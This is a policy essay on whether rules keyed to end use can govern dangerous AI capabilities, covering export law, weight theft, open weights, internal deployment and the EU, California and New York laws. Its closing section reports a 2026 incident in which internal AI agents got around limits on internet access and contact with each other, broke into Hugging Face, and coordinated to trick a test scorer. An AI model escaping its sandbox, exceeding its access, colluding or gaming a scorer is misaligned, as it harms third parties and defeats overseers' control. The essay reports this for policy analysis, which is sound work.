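# Can rules keyed to end use govern dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models?

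## What is an end-use rule, and which dangers come before use?

An end-use rule is a legal rule that applies because of what someone does, or plans to do, with a thing. For example, a company can usually ship an ordinary industrial pump abroad to a dairy without a government licence, but it needs one if it knows that the buyer wants the same pump for making nerve gas. Export law has contained such rules since about 1990. Lawmakers have also written use-based rules for artificial intelligence (AI), such as rules for employers who screen job applicants with software. In June 2026, the United States applied an end-use rule from export law to AI models for the first time.

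Researchers disagree about how far end-use rules can govern AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, advise regulators to target applications and their consequences, and to rely on technical features of the AI itself only in narrow circumstances. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think that rules at the point of use are the wrong tool for many of the most worrying risks. Much of this disagreement is about when the danger arises. A rule about use can address a danger that arises only when somebody uses the AI, but it may come too late for one that exists earlier.

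### What sets a rule off

A rule has a trigger, a person it binds, and a duty. The trigger is the fact or event that makes the duty apply. For example, a woman who drives her own car to work needs an ordinary driving licence, but most cities also require a taxi permit if she starts to carry paying passengers. Carrying paying passengers is the trigger, she is the person bound, and getting the permit is the duty. This is a use trigger because only her use of the car has changed.

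Lawmakers can pick other triggers, and export law combines several. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out when an export of commercial goods, software or technology needs a licence. An exporter who works through BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* has to answer five questions: what the thing is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. (The last covers conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.) The first four correspond to four types of trigger:

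- An item trigger depends on what the thing is. A pharmacist needs to see a prescription before handing over antibiotics, whoever is asking.
- A destination trigger depends on where it is going. A dog can travel around its own country without papers but needs a rabies certificate at many borders.
- A user trigger depends on who gets it. A shopkeeper can sell beer to an adult and not to a child of twelve.
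- A use trigger depends on what the person does with it, as with the taxi.

Two other kinds of trigger matter for AI. A capability trigger depends on what a product can do. In the European Union, an electric bicycle whose motor keeps helping above 25 kilometres an hour counts as a moped, even if its owner never rides that fast. A developer trigger depends on what sort of organisation makes or offers the product. Supervisors inspect a bank because it is a bank, and they keep inspecting it when its products change. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a developer trigger for AI, and offer as an illustration a law that would cover any company spending more than $1 billion a year on the relevant research.

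Capability is an awkward trigger for AI rules because developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have built it. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Caputo (2025) explains that computation used to predict ability fairly well, but may become a poor stand-in as developers find ways to improve models without more training computation.

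### Models, weights and access

Older AI systems had one job. A January 2024 commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives the example of a model that helps a bank decide on loans. It takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant and predicts whether that person will repay. A regulator can tell from the design of such a model how it will be used.

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the maker brings it to market. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract or find a fault in a program. This range comes from training. Wang and colleagues describe the basic exercise for a language model, in which the developer hides words in a huge amount of text and has the model fill in the blanks. To do this well, the model has to build an internal representation of how language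 is structured, which turns out to be useful for tasks that nobody trained it on. Its makers therefore cannot list its uses in advance.

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

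A developer can let other people use a general-purpose model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and run the model there for customers, which lets it keep records, filter requests and cut customers off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People can then run it on their own machines, keep sensitive data there, adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect, and check the developer's claims, all without the developer knowing.

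### From training to harm

Engineers divide the making of an AI system into stages such as data collection, pre-training and fine-tuning. A coarser sequence is more useful for analyzing what triggers a legal rule.

| Stage | What happens | Danger that first arises here |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's computers set the weights | Rivals can train a model with the same ability |
| Stored copy | The weights sit as files on the developer's machines | Theft of the weights |
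| Internal use | The developer tests the model and works with it | Harm to outsiders from those tests or that work |
| Release | Customers get access, or the public gets the weights | Copying through access; publication that nobody can reverse |
| Use | A customer or downloader applies the model to a task | Misuse, discrimination, bad advice |
| Harm | Somebody suffers the result | |

End-use rules were created for the kind of danger in the fifth row. The dangers in the rows above it need a closer look because each comes before use for a different reason.

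A model can be stolen before it is finished. Training runs often fail partway, and developers restart them from saved checkpoints, which are usable copies of the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes, in arguing for early oversight, that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment, and that thieves could take it in the meantime. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a foreign government could steal an algorithmic secret, meaning a better method of training, and build powerful models of its own without stealing a model.

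Leading AI companies use new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The in-house version can be more dangerous than the released one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may get permission to read private code or launch further training runs. In July 2026, models in an in-house cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes this as one of several attacks that summer, some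 of them on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved to the public.

In export law, an end use is what the final recipient does with an item. A model that never leaves the company has no recipient, so the developer's own testing is not an end use, although it is a use in ordinary English. A lawmaker could still write a rule that names such testing as a covered use. That rule would bind the developer from the day it has a working model to test, which would make it hard to distinguish from a rule about developers.

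Release creates two problems. The first affects models that stay on the company's servers. A customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who got highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it helps people follow the leading developers but does not by itself advance the frontier. Still, it transfers the capability before anyone has used it for harm, and the questions used to copy the model can look like any other customer's.

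The second problem is that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models. It adds that the developer loses sight of how people use the model, that users can strip out its safeguards, and that a single stripped version can then spread to many other users. These claims are somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself, helped produce the framework. The framework also notes that running and modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This somewhat reduces the concern about lone criminals, but does much less to reduce the concern about states.

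A rival company or country can train its own model to the same dangerous ability without any contact with the first developer. How soon this happens is disputed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the models leading laboratories use internally are far ahead of the open ones and that the gap is probably widening. (The author works for a company that serves open-weight models.) Both can be right, since the laboratories' internal models may be well ahead of the ones they sell. In either case, a rule about how people use the first developer's model does not delay a rival's.

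### Timing, knowledge and reach

A trigger suits a danger if the duty applies early enough to prevent the harm, the person bound by the duty knows the facts on which it depends, and a court or agency can enforce it against that person.

The tests are stricter in some cases than in others. *Mapping AI Policy*, the Institute for Law & AI's guide for US lawmakers, argues that acting in advance matters most when harm is irreversible, while rules that respond afterwards let society learn from what went wrong. Delay therefore matters much less for a rule on unfair loans than for a rule on published weights, which has almost no effect if it comes late. On reach, the institute notes that ordinary enforcement "requires identifiable defendants within a jurisdiction", which rules out many foreign and anonymous actors. The later sections apply all three tests to actual laws and proposals.

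Hiring is the easy case for an end-use rule. Suppose a state requires any employer that ranks applicants with AI to check the rankings for bias before relying on them. No one can lose a job to the software until an employer uses it, so a duty that starts then still comes before the harm. The employer knows that it is ranking applicants and can see who gets through. Agencies that already police employers can find it because it has premises, a payroll and a legal name.

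The knowledge test is where a careless draft can go wrong. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill on AI in decisions such as hiring, would have required businesses to answer technical questions that even expert researchers might struggle with, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. It also defined a "decision" so loosely that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Brookings pointed out that AI also enters hiring in ways no employer planned, such as when former colleagues use it to draft a reference. A narrower bill could avoid most of these problems. An end-use rule can work for hiring because the harm occurs only when an identifiable employer uses the system.

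An end-use rule applies too late to prevent the theft of a model's weights. A law might forbid anyone to use a general-purpose model to attack a power station. If a thief copies the weights and takes them to another country, that law does not apply until somebody begins an attack. The state may then be able to punish the attacker, if it can find them, but the rule cannot bring the copy back. Theft is already a crime, but the law against it is triggered by the taking, not by later use. A law requiring the developer to guard its files would also need a different trigger, such as what the model can do or how large the developer is.

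The rule in that example applies only once the use happens, but some end-use rules apply earlier. Two families of end-use rules differ on this point. One binds the business that applies the AI, such as the employer or the bank. The other comes from export law and binds the supplier, who may never use the item. BIS tells exporters that they need a licence, even for an otherwise exempt export, if they know that the item is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles to carry them, in the destinations that the regulations name. Lawyers call this a catch-all clause because it can cover goods that appear on no control list.

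A duty on the supplier applies before the goods leave, and it reaches the supplier at home even when the user is abroad. But an exporter has to know what a stranger intends, whereas an employer knows what it is doing with its own software. The arrangement also assumes that a supplier hands something to a recipient, which is not true of most of the early dangers. When a model is stolen, breaks out of an internal test, or is matched by a similar model that a rival trains, the developer has not supplied it to anyone. Published weights do have recipients, but the developer will never meet most of them. Only copying a model through access to it involves a customer whom the supplier could question, and a customer who is collecting answers for that purpose has every reason to lie about it.

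## Why regulate uses rather than models?

Although rules about use come too late to prevent theft, many people who work on AI policy prefer them, mostly because they expect rules about models to work worse.

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares AI to computers. No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is still liable. Perault works on policy for a16z, an investment firm that backs startups, and rules on development could cost those startups money, which is a reason to check the argument closely. But support for it goes well beyond investors. The Center for AI Policy, which opposes the idea, names the chipmaker NVIDIA and IBM as supporters of the idea. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a version of it, and Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion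 from law and computer science.

"Regulate use" can mean two different policies. One makes people do something before they put AI to a listed use, such as writing an impact assessment before they let software rank job applicants. The other punishes wrongdoing regardless of the tool, so the same law applies to fraud by telephone and fraud by chatbot. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball's May 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, calls the second policy conduct-level regulation. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, restricts AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces. Ball sees no obvious reason to forbid a chatbot from guessing a pupil's mood from their face, since a teacher can lawfully do the same.

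### Harm depends on the setting

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Howard (2023) argues that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and that it affects nothing until somebody connects it to something. Howard concludes that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, and that the law should regulate how people use models, especially in risky fields like medicine.

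The argument for regulating uses is strongest for cases like fake reviews. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, banned fake reviews without regulating the makers of the models. A customer who liked a kettle and a spammer who has never seen it can ask a model for the same paragraph, and the model cannot tell them apart. But only the spammer is lying about having bought the kettle, and a rule against fake reviews prohibits that lie.

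Wang and colleagues add that a rule for the model as a whole has to leave out the details that make each use worrying. A children's story raises questions about suitable content, and a legal draft about invented cases and client secrets. The two uses share the model's technical properties, such as the computation used in training, but these are a poor guide to either problem. Wang and colleagues also doubt that tests of the bare model can supply the missing details, because its behaviour changes with the instructions and extra training that each business gives it.

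Whether a rule can wait for use depends on how much anyone can still do between the first harmful use and the harm. On timing, the argument for regulating uses therefore works for the kettle review but fails for theft. Model weights do nothing while they sit on a disk, but a sealed vial of smallpox in a freezer also infects nobody until someone opens it, and governments still control who may keep one.

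Howard's proposal in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) is stricter than "regulate uses rather than models" suggests. Howard would regulate deployment, which means running a system that uses a model's weights, but not release, which means handing over the weights. Deployment includes connecting a half-trained model to outside systems and running a model inside the company, which Howard sees no safety reason to treat differently from selling access. Such a rule would have covered the in-house test in July 2026 from which OpenAI's models broke out. But Howard would leave release unregulated to protect open-weight models, so the rule would not apply to a developer that publishes dangerous weights, or to the theft of weights that nobody is running.

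### What the maker can know

A second argument is about fairness as much as effectiveness. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission on California's SB 1047, Howard (2024) compares a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody ever writes a blackmail note with it. If the maker were liable for the note, only large companies with legal departments would dare to make word processors. Courts already reason in a similar way. Wang and colleagues explain that people are usually liable only for harms they could have foreseen, and that telephone makers are not liable for crimes people plan by telephone.

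Makers of open-weight models have particularly little control over how their models behave after release. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose developers had tuned it to give the government's answers on political questions. When asked about the detention camps in Xinjiang, it called them a lie. Other developers then trained it further, for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version described mass detention and torture. The same method can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues similarly that a regulator who certifies a system cannot predict what it will do with a tool that does not exist yet.

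Use rules do well on the knowledge test for ordinary harms, because the bank knows it is using the model for lending and the model's maker may not, but two problems remain.

A model's maker can find a particular dangerous ability without foreseeing every use. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant answers the comparison of models with everyday tools by pointing out that the law treats some tools differently. Shops may sell chainsaws to the public but not bazookas, although the seller can't predict what a given buyer will do with either. Calling a model a general-purpose tool doesn't settle which of the two it resembles, so somebody has to test it.

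The other problem is that users sometimes know less than the maker. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive would get into a model during training, and that users would have little chance of noticing it. They also think that if a model might blackmail its own user, a duty on that user "plainly makes little sense".

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) tries to close this gap while still regulating by use. He would require any developer selling a model for high-risk work, such as hiring or medicine, to hand over the model itself with its documentation. The buyer could then test it thoroughly and take full responsibility for the result. The buyer would know more about the model, but copies of the weights would be in many more places. Engler admits that the proposal does nothing about what he calls proliferation harms, which come from a model's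 existence and easy availability, and that it probably makes them slightly worse.

### Who obeys a rule on models

Howard argues that rules on models bind only the people who comply, because models are so easy to copy. People can steal a model through hacking, bribery or blackmail, or train their own. In 2023 Howard estimated that training one cost about $100 million, expected the cost to rise, and thought that hundreds of companies could afford even $1 billion. Volunteers could also pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers to train one. Under licensing, only licensed companies and rule-breakers would then have the most powerful models, and everyone else would have only restricted services.

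Some arguments for regulating uses have held up better than others. Training a leading system now takes too many chips to hide easily, and they cost far more than a club of gamers could afford. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms in the United States that develop such systems, and a regulator can find those firms far more easily than their millions of customers. But California cannot license a laboratory in China, and Chinese companies publish strong models.

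A bigger difficulty is that free copying also defeats use rules. A gang with a stolen model in a country that does not extradite is no more likely to obey a law against cyberattacks than a licensing law. Howard's point is a good reason to doubt that any rule will hold once a copy has leaked. Preventing leaks is therefore more valuable, and it is easier to require of the company that holds the files.

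### Existing agencies and free development

Use rules also let governments rely on agencies that already know their fields. The US health privacy law HIPAA was passed before algorithms were widely used in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patients' records, as Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* points out. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress create no new rulemaking body for AI and instead work through existing sector regulators and industry standards. Perault would also give prosecutors more money and technical training, because they may not know how to build a case involving a chatbot.

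This argument is strong for uses that fall within a regulated sector. A medical regulator can visit a hospital and understands what a wrong dose does. But medical, aviation and banking regulators have no role inside an AI company. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation does test leading models, but Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the center's $15 million budget as too small for systematic work, and developers submit to vetting voluntarily. The White House framework partly acknowledges the gap by also asking Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand what frontier models are able to do.

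The last of the usual arguments for regulating uses is that it leaves development free. Perault points to the early internet, when lawmakers regulated websites and browsers but left the underlying protocol, TCP/IP, alone. Startups cannot hire dozens of lawyers, so rules on building models would protect large companies from competition. Wang and colleagues worry that technical rules also distort what people build. The EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that mutate plant genes at random. The resulting crops escaped the restrictions, though they may be no safer.

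The cost of a model rule to startups depends on which developers it covers. The final version of SB 1047 would have covered only models whose training computation cost at least $100 million, which excludes nearly every startup that trains its own model. The better objection seems to be that larger companies could have stopped publishing open-weight models because of the bill, which would have hurt startups that build on them.

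### The SB 1047 veto

Governor Gavin Newsom made similar arguments when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish plans for avoiding mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and to take reasonable care to prevent them. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security.

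The warning about size held up well. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. This counts against measuring danger by training computation, but it doesn't show that the law should look only at uses. The objection about settings is weaker for the dangers SB 1047 was written to address. Whether a model summarises emails or runs a power grid matters a great deal to the people who depend on it, but someone who steals the model gets the same weights in both cases.

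Newsom has supported rules for model developers, though advocates of use rules sometimes cite his veto as if he shared their view. In his veto message, he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols. A year later he signed a different bill, SB 53, which requires developers of advanced models to report on transparency and safety.

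### The exceptions that supporters make

Most careful arguments for regulating uses make an exception for extreme dangers. The IEEE Spectrum essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* adds a separate tier for dual-use hazards. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* begins with punishing harmful uses, but also suggests that a federal office test models for the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and to evade human control. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort, if rules about use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They give catastrophic misuse as a case where acting afterwards may be too late.

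Supporters of use-based rules concede quite a lot by making these exceptions. To place a model in a hazard tier, somebody has to test what it can do before a customer asks for something seriously harmful, so the trigger is a capability even if the law lists it under uses. Once both sides accept this, they mainly disagree about how many dangers belong in the exception and what duties follow. a16z would have the government measure these capabilities, which is much less than requiring a developer to guard its weights.

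### Burden, surveillance and silence

Ball and Ramakrishnan think experience shows that use rules are burdensome, not light as their supporters usually claim, because there are many more users than developers. Texas's HB 1709, with its loose definition of a "decision", would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers and distributors as well as from the businesses that used the AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such rules to push decisions about AI up to senior management, whereas new general-purpose technologies tend to spread best through experiments lower in the organization.

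Perault would agree with much of this. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a 2026 podcast with McCune, he doubts that an impact assessment would often prevent fraud and prefers penalties for the fraudster. Conduct law mostly avoids this objection because it gives honest employers no new forms to fill in. A reader commented on Ball's 2024 essay that conduct law is still broader than oversight of a few leading laboratories. That is true, but people already live under laws against fraud, and applying them to AI adds little burden.

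The surveillance objection comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Hyperdimensional. He argues that to regulate use, the state has to check on everyone's use of everything, and "the natural end result is universal surveillance". Howard raises the same objection to rules on models. He cites Yo Shavit, a researcher who studied how governments could monitor training through computer chips, and who wrote that complete enforcement would mean policing citizens' personal computers.

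Rules on uses and rules on models can often be enforced without intrusive surveillance. A law against biased hiring software needs no more surveillance than other employment law, because rejected applicants can complain and the employer has records. A rule on a handful of huge data centres can be enforced without inspecting gaming computers. Surveillance becomes a serious problem for use rules when the aim is to stop a rare, secret and disastrous use. A company that runs a closed model can look for such uses in its own logs, though this reduces its customers' privacy. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, outsiders cannot see the use without inspecting the machine.

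The remaining objection is that a use rule does not apply until a use occurs. The usual answer is deterrence. Perault expects companies to take precautions on their own to avoid criminal liability. This is reasonable for a bank or a software company, which has a great deal to lose, but less convincing for a foreign intelligence service. Deterrence also depends on the threat reaching whoever could have prevented the harm. The White House framework would forbid states to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models, so states could not use that threat to make developers careful, though federal law might still deter them.

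A better answer is to regulate a step between the model and the harm. Howard suggests controlling access to sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and requiring anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, with advance safety checks for the riskiest connections. Wang and colleagues apply this approach to biological weapons. An attacker with a dangerous idea still has to obtain materials, equipment and skill, then grow, test and spread the agent. Governments can screen orders for biological materials and license researchers who handle dangerous agents. These rules pass the timing test without regulating the model, and they apply whether the attacker's advice came from a stolen model, an open one or a textbook.

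Wang and colleagues warn that AI might weaken these barriers, for example by finding recipes that use ordinary ingredients nobody screens. The approach also works only when the misuse requires a step that is hard to avoid. Growing a pathogen requires physical materials from suppliers who can refuse to sell them, but breaking into a hospital's computers may take only a model, a computer and an internet connection. The hospital can fix its software, but no supplier can stop the attack by refusing a sale.

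## Do current AI laws apply before a model is released?

Supporters of use rules make exceptions for extreme dangers, and those exceptions are already partly law. The European Union, California and New York have passed rules for the few companies that build the largest models, and some of the duties start before a model is released. These early duties are mostly paperwork, such as assessing risks, publishing a plan or reporting an accident. Developers usually do not have to hand over detailed test results until the model is on sale.

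In January 2026, Kwon and Casper reviewed how each of these laws treats a model that stays inside the company. Six months later, OpenAI's models broke out of an in-house test, and officials had to find a law that applied.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates most AI by its purpose. It lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring people for credit and marking exams. Its duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, and on the deployer, which uses the system at work. These duties apply when a system is placed on the market or put into service for one of the listed purposes. A chatbot is not high-risk just because it could rank CVs, but if a recruitment agency turns it into a tool for ranking candidates, the Act can treat the agency as the provider.

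These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay would matter to job applicants, but it would not affect whether the duties cover the theft of model weights or in-house tests, because neither involves a listed use.

The Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 1047. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan training runs this large well ahead, the notice can fall due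 before training ends. The developer must then test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines that store it against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for violations until 2 August 2026.

The Act has a trigger that comes early enough to deal with theft, but its definitions limit how it applies before release. The duties bind providers, and a developer normally becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

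Kwon and Casper think most models that companies use internally are covered anyway. They distinguish a model from a system, which is a model together with the tools, permissions and interface around it. A company that wants real work from a model almost always has to connect it to tools, so it ends up with a system. The Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use". According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

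This is probably too optimistic, because under the same recital the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would have trouble claiming this exemption if its unreleased model writes much of the code for its commercial products, but would have a much better claim if it only tests the model.

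The Act has two more exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Kwon and Casper read it as ending when the company starts to rely on the system internally. The other covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. They think it applies to a model that a laboratory trains to study how deception arises, but not to an assistant that speeds up work on the next commercial model. Both readings are sensible, though nobody had tested them when Kwon and Casper wrote.

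### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks across "the entire model lifecycle", including before release.

The Code has the most direct rule on protecting model weights of any of these laws. A signatory must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and insiders, and adopt protections to match. This is less demanding than the highest security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND, which aim to stop the best-funded states. The protections must last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

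A signatory also has a lot of discretion. Kwon and Casper point out that it defines its own risk tiers and decides what level is acceptable, so it could classify its own offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards. A developer must give the regulator a detailed report on a model, with test results, when it places the model on the market. Until then, the regulator mainly sees a general description of the company's safety process.

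### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither condition requires the model to have been sold or released.

The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. But Kwon and Casper identify several duties that cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential summary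 of those internal risks, normally every quarter.

California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, by outsiders or by its own staff. The law sets no standard for that protection, but the company must publish its policy and can be fined for ignoring it. A company could write a weak policy, though customers, insurers and rivals would be able to read it. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

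The rule on reporting theft is weaker than it looks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the statute counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly kept it, the developer would not normally have to report the theft. That is a strange omission, because the weeks just after a theft are when a government could still act.

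In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). OpenAI denied the claim.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper describe its provisions on internal use as nearly identical to California's. The act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and requires large developers to register with the state every two years. But it lacks California's whistleblower protections and covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

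The federal executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a voluntary framework. Developers can decline to take part without breaking the law, so the order has no trigger like the one in SB 53.

| Rule | Trigger | Whom it binds | Internal use | Security of weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Marketing a system, or putting it into service, for a listed use | Provider and deployer | Only if the company itself puts AI to a listed use | No specific duty | Original start date August 2026; Commission proposed December 2027 or later |
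| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capability, presumed above 10^25 operations, and normally a place on the EU market | Provider | Unsettled | Yes, with detail in the Code | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations | Developer; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Yes, partly tied to "extensive" use | Company must publish and follow its own plan | In force since January 2026 |
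| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Large developers active in New York | Much as in California | Much as in California | Starts January 2027 |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | None | Developers that volunteer | No binding duty | No binding duty | Voluntary |

### Why internal use escapes

Kwon and Casper attribute the poor coverage of internal use to three gaps. They think the gaps come from product law, which assumes that a company finishes a product before selling it and that the danger begins when the product reaches the customer.

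One gap is that the law does not make clear which internal uses it covers. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive", which might refer to how many employees use the model, how long they have used it, or how much the company relies on the results. Suppose three researchers try out a new model, and by the next month it checks most of the company's code, but nobody can say when the trial became ordinary use. A low threshold would fix that but would also cover many harmless experiments.

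Another gap is that companies check compliance at fixed points while the model keeps changing. Companies update released models in distinct versions because customers want a stable product, but staff can retrain an internal model every day, give it new tools, or split it into variants for different jobs. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then adjusts it daily through February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, it need not report anything until the next quarterly summary.

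The EU Code is somewhat better because it calls for a new assessment when the model gets more computation or access to additional tools, regardless of when that happens. But the provider decides whether a change is "material", so many small changes can add up without a new assessment.

The remaining gap in these laws is that regulators know less than companies do about internal models. Regulators can learn about a model on sale from users, journalists, researchers and competitors, but they learn about an internal model mostly from the company. California and New York ask for summaries of risk assessments, but neither gives regulators an independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit protocols and results before and during testing.

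Regulators may also need to know about a model before the law lets them demand information about it. For example, the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials request a developer's code and weights, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would have no effect on a model that never leaves the company.

New York keeps a register of large developers, and Kwon and Casper fault California for not having one. This seems a minor fault, because there are so few such firms that officials can easily identify them. Officials don't know which models those firms are running, with which permissions, or what has recently gone wrong, and neither state's law requires companies to report this routinely. This gap is also the hardest to close. Lawmakers could quickly define "extensive" or shorten a reporting period, but they would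 still depend on what companies report about themselves.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 incident is a good test of these laws because it happened almost entirely before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company trained several research models in May and June that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, with each copy working through a task on its own using tools such as a command line. In many training exercises, the agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact one another, but they found ways around both restrictions.

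An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how serious it was. They fixed what they had found and let cybersecurity tests resume. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests to measure how well the models could hack.

Between 10 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI published a statement disclosing its role. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) described the most capable model involved as an internal prototype that was "never intended for public release".

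OpenAI also invited three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers.

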